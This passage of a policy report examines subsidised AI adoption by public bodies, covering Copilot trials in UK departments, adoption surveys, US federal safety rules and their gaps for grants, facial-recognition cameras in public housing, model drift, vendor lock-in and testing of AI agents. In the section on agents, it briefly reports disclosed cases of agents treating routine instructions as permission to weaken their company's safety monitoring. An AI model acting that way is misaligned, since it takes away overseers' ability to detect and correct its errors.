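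AI may have helped more here than in Wisconsin because the useful information was about individuals. A student's school is a strong predictor of graduation, while officers in the same department presumably differ more in their own records. However, the figures compare AI with the police's existing system, and better fixed rules might have closed part of the gap. The figures also don't show whether misconduct fell.

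### Copilot in UK government

Writing assistants are harder to judge, because staff use them for dozens of small tasks and the usual alternative is to do the task unaided. In late 2024 the UK government began large trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. Three evaluations measured its effects in different ways. GDS's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 12 organisations, and the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) looked more closely at one of them. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took part in the wider trial and also ran its own trial until March 2025. The evaluation of that trial, DWP (2026), is the only one of the three with a large comparison group.

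| | GDS | Department for Business and Trade | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Main data | 7,115 survey responses | 300 diaries | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
| What staff reported | Average time saved per day | Time per task, with Copilot and (estimated) without it | Efficiency on eight routine tasks |
| Comparison group | None | A few colleagues without Copilot | Non-users, adjusted for job, background and attitude to AI |
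| Main result | 26 minutes saved a day | Small savings on most tasks, no robust evidence of higher productivity | 19 minutes saved a day |

The 26-minute figure comes from asking people to choose a range, from under 5 minutes to over an hour, and averaging the midpoints. People are bad at guessing how long they would have taken without a tool. The people who answered were also keener than average. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, while about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the past month. If the 64% who didn't answer saved nothing, the average would be about 9 minutes. If the people who answered guessed correctly, the true average for this group is probably between 9 and 26 minutes.

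The Department for Business and Trade estimated time savings more carefully, by asking whether staff had used what Copilot produced and whether they would have done the task without it. If not, it counted the time as lost. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

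Six staff with Copilot and five without also did short tasks under observation. An analyst scored the results for accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12m 37s | 41m 34s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7m 30s | 7m 43s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10m 47s | 18m 30s | 1.5 | 5 |
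| Analysing data in Excel | 25m 1s | 20m 33s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users wrote better summaries in less than a third of the time. They were slower and less accurate on Excel tasks, even though staff who kept diaries believed Copilot saved them time on data analysis. So few people took part that differences in skill could explain much of these results, but the mismatch is still a good reason not to rely on users' own estimates.

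The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of Copilot collected little data on productivity, which wasn't one of its key aims, so it didn't show that Copilot left productivity unchanged. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement, and some users said they spent the time saved on training or a lunchtime walk.

DWP's comparison with non-users is an advance, but it doesn't settle whether Copilot made users quicker. Licences went to volunteers and people their colleagues had nominated, and nobody measured their work beforehand, so they may already have been quicker than non-users. The results also cover only head-office staff, because frontline workers such as those in jobcentres didn't get Copilot. Australia's trial had the same basic weakness, because it relied on participants' own estimates of the benefits, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Methodological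 limitations*.

None of these trials tested another use of the money, such as better templates or more administrative staff. A rough calculation suggests that Copilot could be better value than extra staff even if the real savings are small. If a licence costs £20 a month and staff time costs £24 an hour, the price of each licence would buy 50 minutes of an extra colleague's time a month, or two and a half minutes per working day. Copilot is the better deal if it saves each user more time than that and they use the time well. Even the pessimistic figure of 9 minutes is well above this threshold. The calculation leaves out training and the cost of mistakes, and better templates might be cheaper than either option. The Department for Business and Trade was still working on its value-for-money assessment when it published.

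### Better models and lower prices

AI models have become much more capable and much cheaper since these trials. The poor results for Excel and slides are the most likely to be out of date, because they reflect what the software could do in 2024. A department could check this with little effort by using current tools to repeat the observed tasks, which took eleven people about an hour each.

Progress should matter less for predicting dropout or unemployment. A more capable model still can't predict that a local employer will start hiring in March or that a student's family will move. Richer data might help, but the Wisconsin argument doesn't depend on the individual scores being poor.

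Lower prices shift the balance somewhat towards better prediction. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that if improving predictions costs a quarter as much as adding capacity, it is the better choice in more situations, but an office that can interview only a few people still benefits more from interviewing additional people. Training staff and collecting data also cost money, and those costs don't fall just because the model gets cheaper.

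Using AI to do the interviews could be a bigger change. If a chatbot could hold a useful first conversation for €1 instead of €50, the office in the example could talk to all 1,000 jobseekers for €1,000 and would hardly need to predict anything. The German study didn't cover this, and it isn't clear that a chatbot would learn as much as a good caseworker. But offices may now be able to add capacity without adding people, which weakens the study as an argument for hiring.

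AI also makes some non-AI options cheaper. An agency can use a model to help rewrite a confusing form or to write a program that follows fixed rules, then keep using the result for years without any AI. An agency that last priced new software in 2023 should therefore get new prices for both the non-AI option and the AI one.

### What cheaper AI doesn't change

A simple method is easier to explain. A caseworker can go through a one-page decision tree with a jobseeker and point to the answer that determined the result. A modern AI model can write a fluent explanation of its decision, but that explanation may not match how it reached it. This matters most where people have a right to challenge the result.

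The law can rule out a tool however well it works, as the Danish municipality of Køge found with its model for predicting hospital admissions. A simpler way of making predictions about each patient might well have had the same legal problem. Options that don't profile individuals, such as sending more money to struggling schools or offering every patient the same check-up, are legally safer.

Mistakes can also cost far more than the software. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month with an AI model that costs £2,000 a month to run. If 1% of the decisions are wrong and each costs £200 to put right, errors cost £20,000 a month. Cutting the price of the model by 90% would lower the total only from £22,000 to £20,200. A slower method that got 0.5% wrong would cost £10,000 in errors, so the agency could spend up to £10,200 a month running it before the total exceeded that of the discounted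 model.

By the same calculation, AI is the better option wherever it makes fewer mistakes than staff, which may be increasingly common. The result also depends on how mistakes affect people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that a false alarm does no harm, which is reasonable when it leads to an unnecessary interview but would not be if it led to a cut in someone's benefits. Simple methods don't always make fewer mistakes either, as Robodebt's averaging rule showed.

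## Are public bodies adopting AI too slowly without subsidy?

Turning down a good AI system can waste as much public money as buying a bad one. If a system would save an agency £1m a year after costs, a three-year delay in adopting it loses the public £3m. That loss is unlikely to prompt an inquiry, because the service carries on as before. Supporters of subsidy argue that agencies often delay or reject good systems for reasons that have little to do with the systems' quality. If they are right, subsidies may only be offsetting obstacles to adoption.

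### Inertia and budgets

Existing ways of working already have staff and a line in the budget, so a new idea has to be more than slightly better to replace them. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that US city departments ran between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a small change in how the city communicated with residents, such as a reworded letter. By 2021 the cities had adopted only 27% of the changes. They adopted 30% of the changes that clearly worked, barely more than the 25% they adopted of those that had no effect or backfired. Whether the city already sent a similar letter mattered most. Cities adopted 14 of 21 changes to existing communications, but only 6 of 52 new communications.

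Public bodies do pass up improvements that work and cost almost nothing, such as clearer letters. But a fund reserved for AI can displace simple options like these, which inertia also holds back, so it would favour one neglected option over another. Inertia may even be weaker for some kinds of AI, because an assistant inside Word changes something staff already use, while a redesigned claims process is new to everyone.

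Budget timing is a better argument for a subsidy specific to AI. US agencies start preparing a budget 18 months before the financial year begins, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study based on agencies' AI inventories and interviews with technologists at eight agencies. To get money for the year starting in October 2026, an agency had to start planning in about April 2025, four months before the first one-dollar deals. It could only guess what AI would be able to do by then, or what it would cost.

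This is a good reason to have money that agencies can get quickly, and AI changes faster than most of what they buy. But the money need not be reserved for AI, since an agency with a sudden backlog could also use it to hire temporary clerks. Brookings itself recommends flexible, pooled funding for technology projects in general.

### Blame and slow purchasing

Officials also have personal reasons to be cautious. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of saving £1m and a 20% chance of losing £1m. On average, the public gains £0.6m. But if a failure would hurt the official's career five times as much as a success would help it, the official does better to say no:

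0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2

A grant that covers a project's cost doesn't change this calculation, because the official still gets the blame if the project fails. It can still help by showing that people higher up want the project. Technologists told Brookings that successful pilots had depended on a supervisor who explicitly allowed them to experiment, and that White House directives had given them cover. But a directive can also show this support, and it costs far less than a grant fund.

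Fear of blame probably holds back AI more than ordinary software. Staff can trace why a database query went wrong, but they may not be able to explain why a model flagged someone for investigation. A failure is also likely to attract attention, because about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. Some of the caution is justified, though. Brookings found that agencies hadn't supplied all the required information on how they manage risks for more than 85% of the high-impact AI in use in 2025. A subsidy that overcomes caution without paying for risk management could do more harm than good.

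Purchasing is slow mostly because of rules. A US agency needs a security authorisation before it can use a system, and a major change to the system typically triggers a new assessment. This suits software that rarely changes better than it suits AI. The Paperwork Reduction Act can add six to nine months when an agency wants to collect information from the public, and it also covers some changes to forms. That delay makes it harder to improve a system from users' feedback. An agency with a grant has to follow the same rules.

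### Lessons for everyone else

A more general argument for subsidy rests on the spillovers described earlier, the lessons that other agencies get for free. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, model two districts that can copy each other's successes. An experiment costs k and succeeds with probability p, and a success is worth 1 to each district that uses it. In the simplest case, where both districts want the same thing:

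- A district on its own experiments if p > k.
- If its neighbour is already experimenting, its own experiment helps it only when the neighbour's fails, so it goes ahead only if p(1 − p) > k.
- The two districts together gain from the second experiment if 2p(1 − p) > k.

Suppose two councils can copy each other's successful AI trials, and a success is worth £1m to each. A trial costs £0.4m and has a one in two chance of success. A council on its own would run the trial, because the expected benefit of £0.5m exceeds the cost. If its neighbour is already running one, a second trial is worth only £0.25m to the council, so it waits. But the second trial would be worth £0.5m to the two councils together, which is more than it costs. A subsidy of a little over £0.15m would be enough to persuade the council to run it. If ten councils could copy the result, the second trial would be worth £2.5m to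 them together.

The same argument would support subsidising experiments that don't involve AI. If the second council were testing a shorter form instead, its neighbours would learn just as much. A subsidy for AI alone would be justified only if the lessons from AI were more valuable than other lessons, or less likely to emerge without help.

There is some case for subsidizing early trials, because other public bodies can learn from them. Thousands of public bodies do similar work, such as sorting post, and the first to try a tool can settle a legal question for the rest, as some Danish municipalities did. But lessons about AI go out of date quickly, and Brookings warns that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches scale. AI companies also have a reason to pay for early trials, because they can sell what they learn to the next customer. Hardly anyone makes money by spreading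 improvements that don't use AI, such as a shorter form, so experiments with those may need the subsidy more.

Callander and Harstad also find that districts choose the wrong experiments, deliberately picking projects that are less useful to their neighbours to stop them from waiting and copying. Real councils are more likely to end up with such projects by accident, by building a tool around their own case system, but the result is the same. A subsidy meant to produce shared lessons should therefore depend on whether other bodies can use them.

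### What staff do without a subsidy

Many public employees started using AI before their employers did. For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. Of these, 74% had used some form of AI at work, including 11% who had since stopped. The gap between workers and employers was largest in the seven EU countries.

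| | Had used generative AI at work | Said their organisation had adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 55% | 36% |
| US | 70% | 32% |
| EU | 65% | 19% |
| South Africa | 84% | just over 50% |

These figures are probably too high for public employees in general. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and its users are likely to be comfortable with technology. The survey was in English everywhere, only 59 respondents were in France, and Esnaashari and colleagues didn't weight the answers to match each country's workforce. South Africans made up a quarter of the sample, and 91% of them had used AI. Without them, the overall figure falls from 74% to about 69%. The figures for organisations also measure shares of workers rather than shares of organisations, and some workers may not know what their employer has bought.

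The survey took place five months before the first one-dollar deals, so the deals can't explain why so many Americans in it had used AI. But it is a poor baseline for measuring what the deals changed, because only about 180 of the US respondents worked for the federal government.

Even with these limits, the survey shows that some adoption happens without a subsidy to the employer. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes two agencies in Brazil's Federal District that used free versions of commercial AI tools because they had no budget for paid ones. The paper argues that public bodies mainly lack training, though its author teaches AI at the district's school of government and so has an interest in that conclusion. The free versions were a kind of vendor discount, but nobody had to set up a fund to provide them. If a fund buys chatbots for staff who already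 use them, adoption rises by less than the number of licences bought.

Subsidized official tools may make public workers' use of AI safer. Esnaashari and colleagues think that workers without official tools are probably using consumer products on consumer terms, where privacy is most at risk. Guidance alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Only 8% of UK respondents had heard of the government's framework for generative AI more than a year after it came out. If an agency refuses to buy a chatbot, its staff may therefore paste residents' details into personal accounts.

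For such an agency, the realistic choice is between official and unofficial AI, and paying for the official kind could be worthwhile even if it saves no time. This is an argument for funding AI in particular, because staff can't unofficially bring in other things the agency might fund, such as extra clerks. Its strength depends on how many staff put confidential information into personal accounts, and how many would stop if they had an approved tool. The survey didn't measure either. The argument also applies mainly to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which caseworkers can open on their own phones, because they can't get something like a claims triage system on their own.

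### How slow is adoption?

US agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times as many as in 2023. Adoption therefore does not seem slow, but it looks uneven. Brookings found that five large agencies accounted for over half of the uses, while the 11 small agencies that reported any had 60 in total, or about 2%. Large agencies averaged 211 uses each, compared with five at small agencies.

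Large agencies, with more than 15,000 employees, report more uses of AI than small ones, with fewer than 1,000, but much of the gap may just reflect size. An agency with 42,000 staff and 211 uses has about as many uses per person as one with 1,000 staff and five uses. The counts are also rough, because a chatbot for a whole department can count as one use and some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages. Where agencies gave the status of a project, nearly 60% of projects were still pilots or at an earlier stage.

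Norway's National Audit Office was more critical in *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024), which covers about 200 agencies from 2018 to 2023. Fewer than half had any experience with AI, and fewer than 20% of those without experience planned to adopt it. The auditors called the digitalisation ministry's efforts "unsatisfactory", the mildest of their three levels of criticism. They defined AI broadly enough to include simple software bots, and more than half of the systems they counted used only simple models. But they left out off-the-shelf tools such as ChatGPT unless an agency had adapted them or built them into another system.

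Whether this is too slow depends on how much the agencies were missing. The auditors cite an estimate that AI could save the public sector work equal to 155,000 full-time jobs a year. The consultancy Menon used GPT-4, an AI model, to estimate how much AI could be used in different jobs, then multiplied by the number of people employed. In October 2025 the auditors revised their footnote to explain this method and its uncertainty. Even a precise figure wouldn't show whether AI would do the work better or more cheaply than another option. Several ministries told the auditors that agencies should choose whatever technology suits their tasks, and an agency with no plans for AI may have made a good choice.

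Norwegian adoption has since sped up. In Ramboll's *IT i praksis 2026*, a survey of public bodies, the share using AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 54% in 2025 and 66% in 2026. Only 26% of state bodies responded, but a separate survey of state bodies also found AI use rising, from 34% in autumn 2023 to 70% in spring 2025, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Dobling av KI-bruk i staten på halvannet år*.

A large AI fund probably did not start this, because the national AI strategy included no funding commitment when the audit came out. The spread of chatbots and a government target of 80% by the end of 2025 are more likely causes. Most of the use is fairly simple. In 2026, 59% of public bodies used AI daily to analyse documents and write drafts, but only 5% used it daily to make predictions. A subsidy is therefore more likely to change decisions about predictive systems, where the Wisconsin and German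 studies suggest a simpler option can do nearly as well.

### Do AI funds pay for what is missing?

The largest barriers in Ramboll's survey were a lack of skills, which 42% of public bodies called large or very large, and uncertainty about risk, at 37%. Both had grown since 2025. Cost was a large barrier for 47% of municipalities but only 23% of state bodies. This supports giving municipalities more money, but a municipality that can't afford AI probably can't afford extra staff or new software either, so the money needn't be reserved for AI.

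AI funds only partly help public bodies build skills. Brookings found that fewer than 3% of the 56,000 technical jobs the US government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. Most AI funds pay for temporary projects, so they don't cover the ongoing cost of permanent experts. Danish teams reported better skills after their grant projects, but some of the people who had gained those skills then left.

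Poor data and old systems are easier to fix with one-off money. *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues, 2025) drew on 43 studies and consultations with 21 experts to identify 13 data-related obstacles, including poor data quality and inadequate infrastructure. In Norway, about half of the people the auditors surveyed about AI systems had struggled to get good data. The US modernisation fund's Prepare track pays for this kind of repair, but a grant for a single AI tool may cover only the data the tool needs. Better data also helps agencies that never buy AI, so a general fund could pay for it just as well.

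Funding a project does little to fix unclear law. Norway's welfare agency still had no clear legal basis for using personal data in AI in 2024, although the data protection authority had raised the problem in January 2022. The state pension fund, under the same ministry, had one. The data protection authority also runs a scheme that gives selected AI projects free legal guidance, but only five central government projects had taken part since 2020. One never got an answer to its question, and the auditors saw little sign that the lessons had helped others. Clearer legislation would help every agency and would probably cost less than a handful of failed projects.

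AI funds may also fail to reach the agencies that most need help. After its 2024 call, the US modernisation fund put $51m into AI-related projects, and more than half went to two awards to the Departments of Commerce and State. Applicants have to produce extensive documents and detailed plans, which is hardest for agencies with few staff. Several Norwegian agencies asked instead for shared systems and cloud services, which can be too expensive for a small agency to set up alone. A government could pay for these once, and agencies could use them whether or not they adopt AI.

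## How does subsidised adoption affect safe use of advanced AI?

A public body can have good reasons to buy an AI system and still use it unsafely. Safe use requires someone to test the system, watch for mistakes, and switch it off if it is faulty. A funder can make this harder by attaching no safety conditions to its money, paying for the system but not for the checks, or setting deadlines that leave little time for testing. It can also help make the body too dependent on the system to stop using it. There is good evidence that public bodies have these problems, but much less that subsidies cause them, because agencies run into most of them when they spend their own money too.

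### Federal safety rules don't cover grants

OMB's 2025 memo on federal AI, known as M-25-21, sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies must:

- test the system before using it, in a way that reflects real conditions, and plan how to reduce the risks
- write an impact assessment, which someone outside the project reviews and the official accepting the risk signs
- monitor the system for worsening performance and for harm
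- train the staff who operate it
- keep suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal
- let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work, but must recertify the waiver every year. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace the Biden and Trump administrations' versions of the rules to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

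The practices apply to AI that federal agencies, or others acting on their behalf, develop, use or acquire. A city that buys AI with a federal grant is using it for its own purposes, so it doesn't have to follow the practices. In the 2024 version of the memo, OMB explicitly exempted grants. Bateyko and Levy think this was deliberate, because advocacy groups had asked OMB during the consultation to include them. The Biden administration did attach risk controls to grants in its biosecurity policy, which came from the same executive order, so it evidently thought grants could carry such conditions.

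Each agency can still write its own safety conditions into a funding notice, but only nine of the notices that Bateyko and Levy studied had conditions specific to AI. They also found only two brief mentions of grants in 22 agencies' plans for following the 2024 memo. If an agency leaves a condition out of a notice, it can rarely add it once the funding has begun.

### Cameras in public housing

The Department of Housing and Urban Development gives about $10m a year in security grants to the local authorities that run public housing. For *Eyes on the poor*, a Washington Post investigation, MacMillan (2023) asked authorities what they had bought with the money. Of 41 that had bought new cameras with a grant, 11 said their systems had facial recognition, and six said they planned to use it.

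Scott County in Virginia used a $250,000 grant to install 80 cameras, about one for every two residents. Officials then uploaded photos of everyone they had banned from the property, so that the cameras could detect them. When MacMillan wrote, the system had made one match, which was correct. In Steubenville, Ohio, the housing authority used footage in court to help evict a man who had spat in a hallway and a woman who had taken a cart from the laundry room, though its director said there were other concerns about both. HUD said it had never intended the grants to be used to punish lease violations, but that this use "is not a violation of the grant terms".

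HUD changed the rules after the Post showed it the evidence. HUD's *Emergency Safety and Security Grants Annual Funding Notification and Application Process* (2023) barred authorities from spending future security grants on "automated surveillance and facial recognition technology". The notice didn't define either term, and authorities that already had such cameras could keep using them. The 2025 grant round ran under the same notice, according to PHADA's *HUD Accepting Applications for FY 25 Public Housing Emergency Safety and Security*, so the ban still applied.

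The seven practices might have helped prevent the harm in Scott County if they had applied to grants. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency relies on it to identify people by their faces in public places, so the county would have had to test the system before using it. The research firm IPVM tested a camera from Verkada, the company that supplied Scott County, and found that about 15% of its matches were wrong. When people wore masks or the camera saw them at an angle, up to 85% were wrong. Verkada said that its own tests found more than 99% accuracy and that IPVM hadn't used the most precise setting. A trial on site could have shown the county which figure was closer to the system's accuracy in its own hallways.

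The practices would have done little for the tenants in Steubenville. Their evictions relied on ordinary footage rather than face matches, so they would have needed a rule about the cameras' purpose rather than about AI, such as one that let authorities use them only against serious threats to safety. Grant conditions also don't cover cameras bought with other money. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the housing authority used software to find every movement near a resident's front door over several months, but it had paid for its cameras out of its normal annual budget.

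HUD has since asked housing authorities, but not required them, to use surveillance only to identify threats to residents' safety. Its public housing chief, Monocchio (2023), made the request and told them that there had been "verified instances" of over-monitoring. HUD's *Written Testimony of the Department of Housing and Urban Development* (2024) says that the ban on buying facial recognition covers only the security grants, so authorities can still buy it with other HUD money. HUD keeps no list of which of the more than 2,700 authorities use it.

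In 2025 GAO found that HUD's guidance on facial recognition gave no specific direction on managing privacy risks or sharing data with the police. Most of the housing authorities it interviewed weren't sure how to get tenants' consent. FedScoop's *Public housing reps want HUD guidance on facial recognition, GAO says* reports that HUD had "no plans" to say more because it wanted to preserve the authorities' autonomy.

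The current security grants also pay mostly for equipment such as cameras, doors and lighting, and the 2023 notice rules out patrols and the salaries of security staff. An authority with a drug problem therefore can't use this fund to get a guard or a counsellor. An earlier HUD programme, which ended in 2002, provided more than $100m a year for services such as drug rehabilitation as well as for security. Steubenville's director said she would like to do more to help tenants but had no money for new services.

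That doesn't prove the cameras were the worse choice. Officials in Richmond, Virginia, said new cameras had helped solve 10 of the 14 homicides in the city's public housing in the previous year. But few of the authorities MacMillan contacted could provide such data, and nobody compared cameras with guards or counselling. Some authorities may have acquired AI without looking for it, because Verkada's entry-level package, which starts at less than $1,200, comes with facial recognition installed.

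### Paying for the system but not the checks

HUD's security grants don't cover monitoring fees or maintenance contracts, so a housing authority has to pay for them itself. This is a bigger problem with AI than with an ordinary camera, because an AI system can get worse even if the authority changes nothing, which engineers call model drift. For example, the system may make more mistakes than it did in testing if claimants start describing their problems differently or the vendor updates the model.

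Suppose the error rate of a claims agency's AI system has doubled from 2% to 4% since it was new. If staff check 200 random cases a month, they should expect to find eight mistakes instead of four, which could just be bad luck. After six months they would have checked 1,200 cases and found about 48 mistakes instead of 24, which is very unlikely to be chance. If each check takes 15 minutes and staff time costs £24 an hour, six months of checking costs £7,200. That is little compared with the price of most AI systems, but it is a running cost, which a grant for one-off projects usually doesn't cover. If nobody budgets for it, the agency may not notice that the error rate has risen.

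GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies in depth. Officials at all four agencies and the Department of Commerce said it was hard to know how to test AI before and after buying it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology said well-defined tests suitable for every AI system don't yet exist. Staff on an Army project said government buyers often underestimate the total cost because they think only about training a model and forget the infrastructure it needs later. GAO warned that agencies may find some of the systems they buy too expensive to keep running.

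GAO chose its 13 cases for variety, so they don't show how common the problems are. But the agencies were mostly buying AI under ordinary contracts, so agencies can evidently overlook upkeep even without a grant. A grant plausibly makes this worse, because applicants have to describe a project with an end date. Some teams in the Danish projects described earlier hadn't budgeted for retraining their models, which is consistent with this.

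### How agencies met the 2026 deadline

Agencies needed enough staff and money to carry out the seven practices by the April 2026 deadline. Alder asked 28 agencies whether they had done so. The Departments of Labor, State and Veterans Affairs, NASA, GSA and the Environmental Protection Agency had met the requirements. Others still had work to do or had reclassified some of their AI, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

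An agency that decides a system isn't high-impact no longer has to follow any of the seven practices for it. Alder reported that several agencies changed their public lists of AI uses around the deadline, and that some removed the high-impact label. Some of these changes were probably correct, since agencies had been unsure what the label covered. But relabelling a system is much cheaper than testing it. OMB requires an official to justify the decision in writing only if the use is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

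In hiring, for example, there is a lot of room for judgement about whether an AI is high-impact. OMB presumes that it is if an agency uses its output as a main basis for screening job applicants. In August 2026 the government's personnel office told agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions are compatible if a person really makes the decision. But if a recruiter receives 400 applications and reads only the 20 that the AI ranks highest, the AI has in effect rejected the other 380.

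Staffing also affects the practices. According to Alder, the agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC, described funding and staffing as "pressures" on its work, including its work on AI. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that keeping a human in the loop, meaning having a person check what AI does, was "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Three weeks earlier, the Technology Modernization Fund had awarded the department $62.3m for two projects that include AI. Those projects may well have enough reviewers, but the fund doesn't pay for the ordinary staff who would check the technology.

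There is no direct comparison between subsidised systems and others. A researcher could make one by identifying which high-impact systems on agencies' public lists were bought with a special fund or at a promotional price, then checking whether those were more likely to miss the deadline, get a waiver or lose the high-impact label.

### What it takes to stop

OMB's rule that agencies must stop using AI that doesn't comply only works if they are able to stop. Stopping is easiest before staff depend on the system. The Department of Veterans Affairs tried a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers. It dropped the tool in January 2023, before putting it into regular use, because the tool didn't improve enough on what the department already had to justify the cost. By February 2026, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had also retired two of the AI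 tools that GAO examined.

The government-wide ban on Anthropic's products in early 2026 shows what happens when agencies have to stop using an AI system they have already adopted. The ban arose from a dispute between the government and the company, not from a fault in Claude, but agencies would have had to take similar steps if someone had found a fault. At HHS, staff who used Claude for general work could switch to another approved chatbot at short notice.

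Moving Elsa, the FDA's chatbot, from Claude to Gemini was a bigger job. Two models can respond quite differently to the same instructions, so staff who switch a system like this have to rewrite some of the instructions, check whether the answers are still good, and learn the new model's typical mistakes. It isn't clear how much of this work the FDA did, or how long it took.

An agency would also have to repeat much of the formal safety work for a high-impact system. OMB requires agencies to plan for reassessment after a "significant modification", meaning an update that changes a system's impact so much that earlier tests are misleading. Replacing the underlying model would often qualify. An agency forced to switch must therefore either go without the system while it tests the new version or use a version it hasn't fully tested.

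An agency that can't afford to leave a vendor also has trouble getting that vendor to fix problems. Suppose an agency will use a system for two more years, and an update causes mistakes that cost $60,000 a year to correct. If switching suppliers costs $20,000, the agency can leave and avoid $120,000 in mistakes, so the vendor has a good reason to fix the problem. If switching costs $150,000, the agency is better off staying, and the vendor can guess this, so it has less reason to fix the problem. A lower switching cost is enough to keep the agency if other people bear some of the cost of the mistakes. If claimants bear $40,000 of the $60,000 each year, the mistakes cost the agency only $40,000 over two years, and it would stay even if switching cost $50,000.

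This is economic reasoning, and there is no published case of an agency that asked for a safety term, was refused, and accepted the refusal because it couldn't leave the vendor. The closest case is HHS, which switched Claude off and said seven months later, in October, that only Claude would meet its needs. Saying this publicly weakens a department's position in any negotiation, including one about safety. As discussed earlier, though, the promotional price can explain only part of this dependence.

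The discounts may even have made the ban easier for HHS to follow. HHS had taken up two of them, but at full price it might have bought only one chatbot and had nothing to switch to.

FEMA couldn't give its state partners the results of a tool that assessed disaster damage because it hadn't secured the rights to those results when it signed the contract. Agencies that don't secure rights to their own data and results could have similar trouble when they change suppliers. OMB has told agencies to consider terms that prevent lock-in, but they have to do this before they sign, when a free or nearly free product gives them little reason to read the contract closely.

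### Deadlines and AI agents

A chatbot usually gives its answer to a person, who can ignore it. An AI agent carries out tasks itself, such as changing a record or resetting an account, so its mistakes may take effect before anyone sees them. Public funds have begun to pay for agents, as in the State Department project described earlier.

In the same year, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had misbehaved. In some, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. These cases are a good reason to test an agent thoroughly before giving it access to important systems, although they don't show how agents behave in subsidised government projects.

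How much testing is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. If an agent completes 3,000 realistic test tasks without a serious error, its owner can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, because an agent with that error rate would get through 3,000 tasks cleanly only about 5% of the time:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At 100 supervised tasks a day, this takes six working weeks. That may be enough for an agent that sorts help-desk requests. If the agent can cut off someone's benefits, the agency might want to be sure that the rate is below one in 10,000, which would take 30,000 tasks, or well over a year at the same pace. The calculation holds only if the test tasks resemble the real ones and the model stays the same, so a major update could mean starting again.

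Funding deadlines don't necessarily reduce the time agencies have for testing. The July 2026 call gave agencies little time to write their proposals, but they do most of their testing after they have won the money. The fund's staged payments protect that testing if one of the benchmarks is a thorough test, but undermine it if the benchmarks are all about getting the agent into use. Repayment may add some pressure, because an agency that has to repay from its own budget will want savings soon.

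The best evidence that rushing reduces testing comes from GAO. FEMA wanted an AI tool to help communities plan for disasters, but would have missed key deadlines if it had gone through the usual process for a new contract. It used an existing contract instead, which didn't let it require the vendor to keep testing and improving the tool after the purchase. GAO doesn't say whether the deadlines were related to funding. The tool is one of the two that FEMA has since retired.

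The Defense Department had a similar problem with Maven, a system that picks out potential targets in images for people to assess. Officials told GAO that the department first funded Maven without clear written requirements because it wanted the new capabilities as quickly as possible. They then found they couldn't hold vendors accountable for their weekly work, and are now adding performance requirements before awarding the next contracts.

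Slow procurement can also make AI use less safe. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new. An agency may therefore end up with an old model that makes mistakes a newer one would avoid. Much of the delay comes from market research and contract approvals, however, so agencies could save time there and still test properly.

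OMB's practices also suit systems that score or rank people better than they suit agents. An agency decides whether a system is high-impact based on how it uses the output. But an agent used to sort help-desk requests could do a lot of damage if it can also reset passwords. OMB's definition includes AI that significantly affects sensitive or classified information, so an agent with broad access might qualify. An agency could easily miss this if it classifies the agent by its assigned task.

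Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests that public bodies review their AI every three or six months, looking in particular at model updates, dependence on suppliers and how much a system now does on its own. Xavier also proposes deciding in advance what kind of incident would automatically suspend a system. Both ideas are sensible, but Xavier hasn't tested them, and the reviews would need other funding after a grant ended.

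### Can central deals make AI safer?

Supporters of central deals can fairly reply that agencies often do worse when they buy alone. Officials at all the agencies GAO spoke to said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI and would like contract terms that someone had already checked. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined kept systematic records of what it had learned. A small agency is unlikely to have a lawyer who knows what to ask an AI company for, whereas GSA can negotiate good terms once for all agencies.

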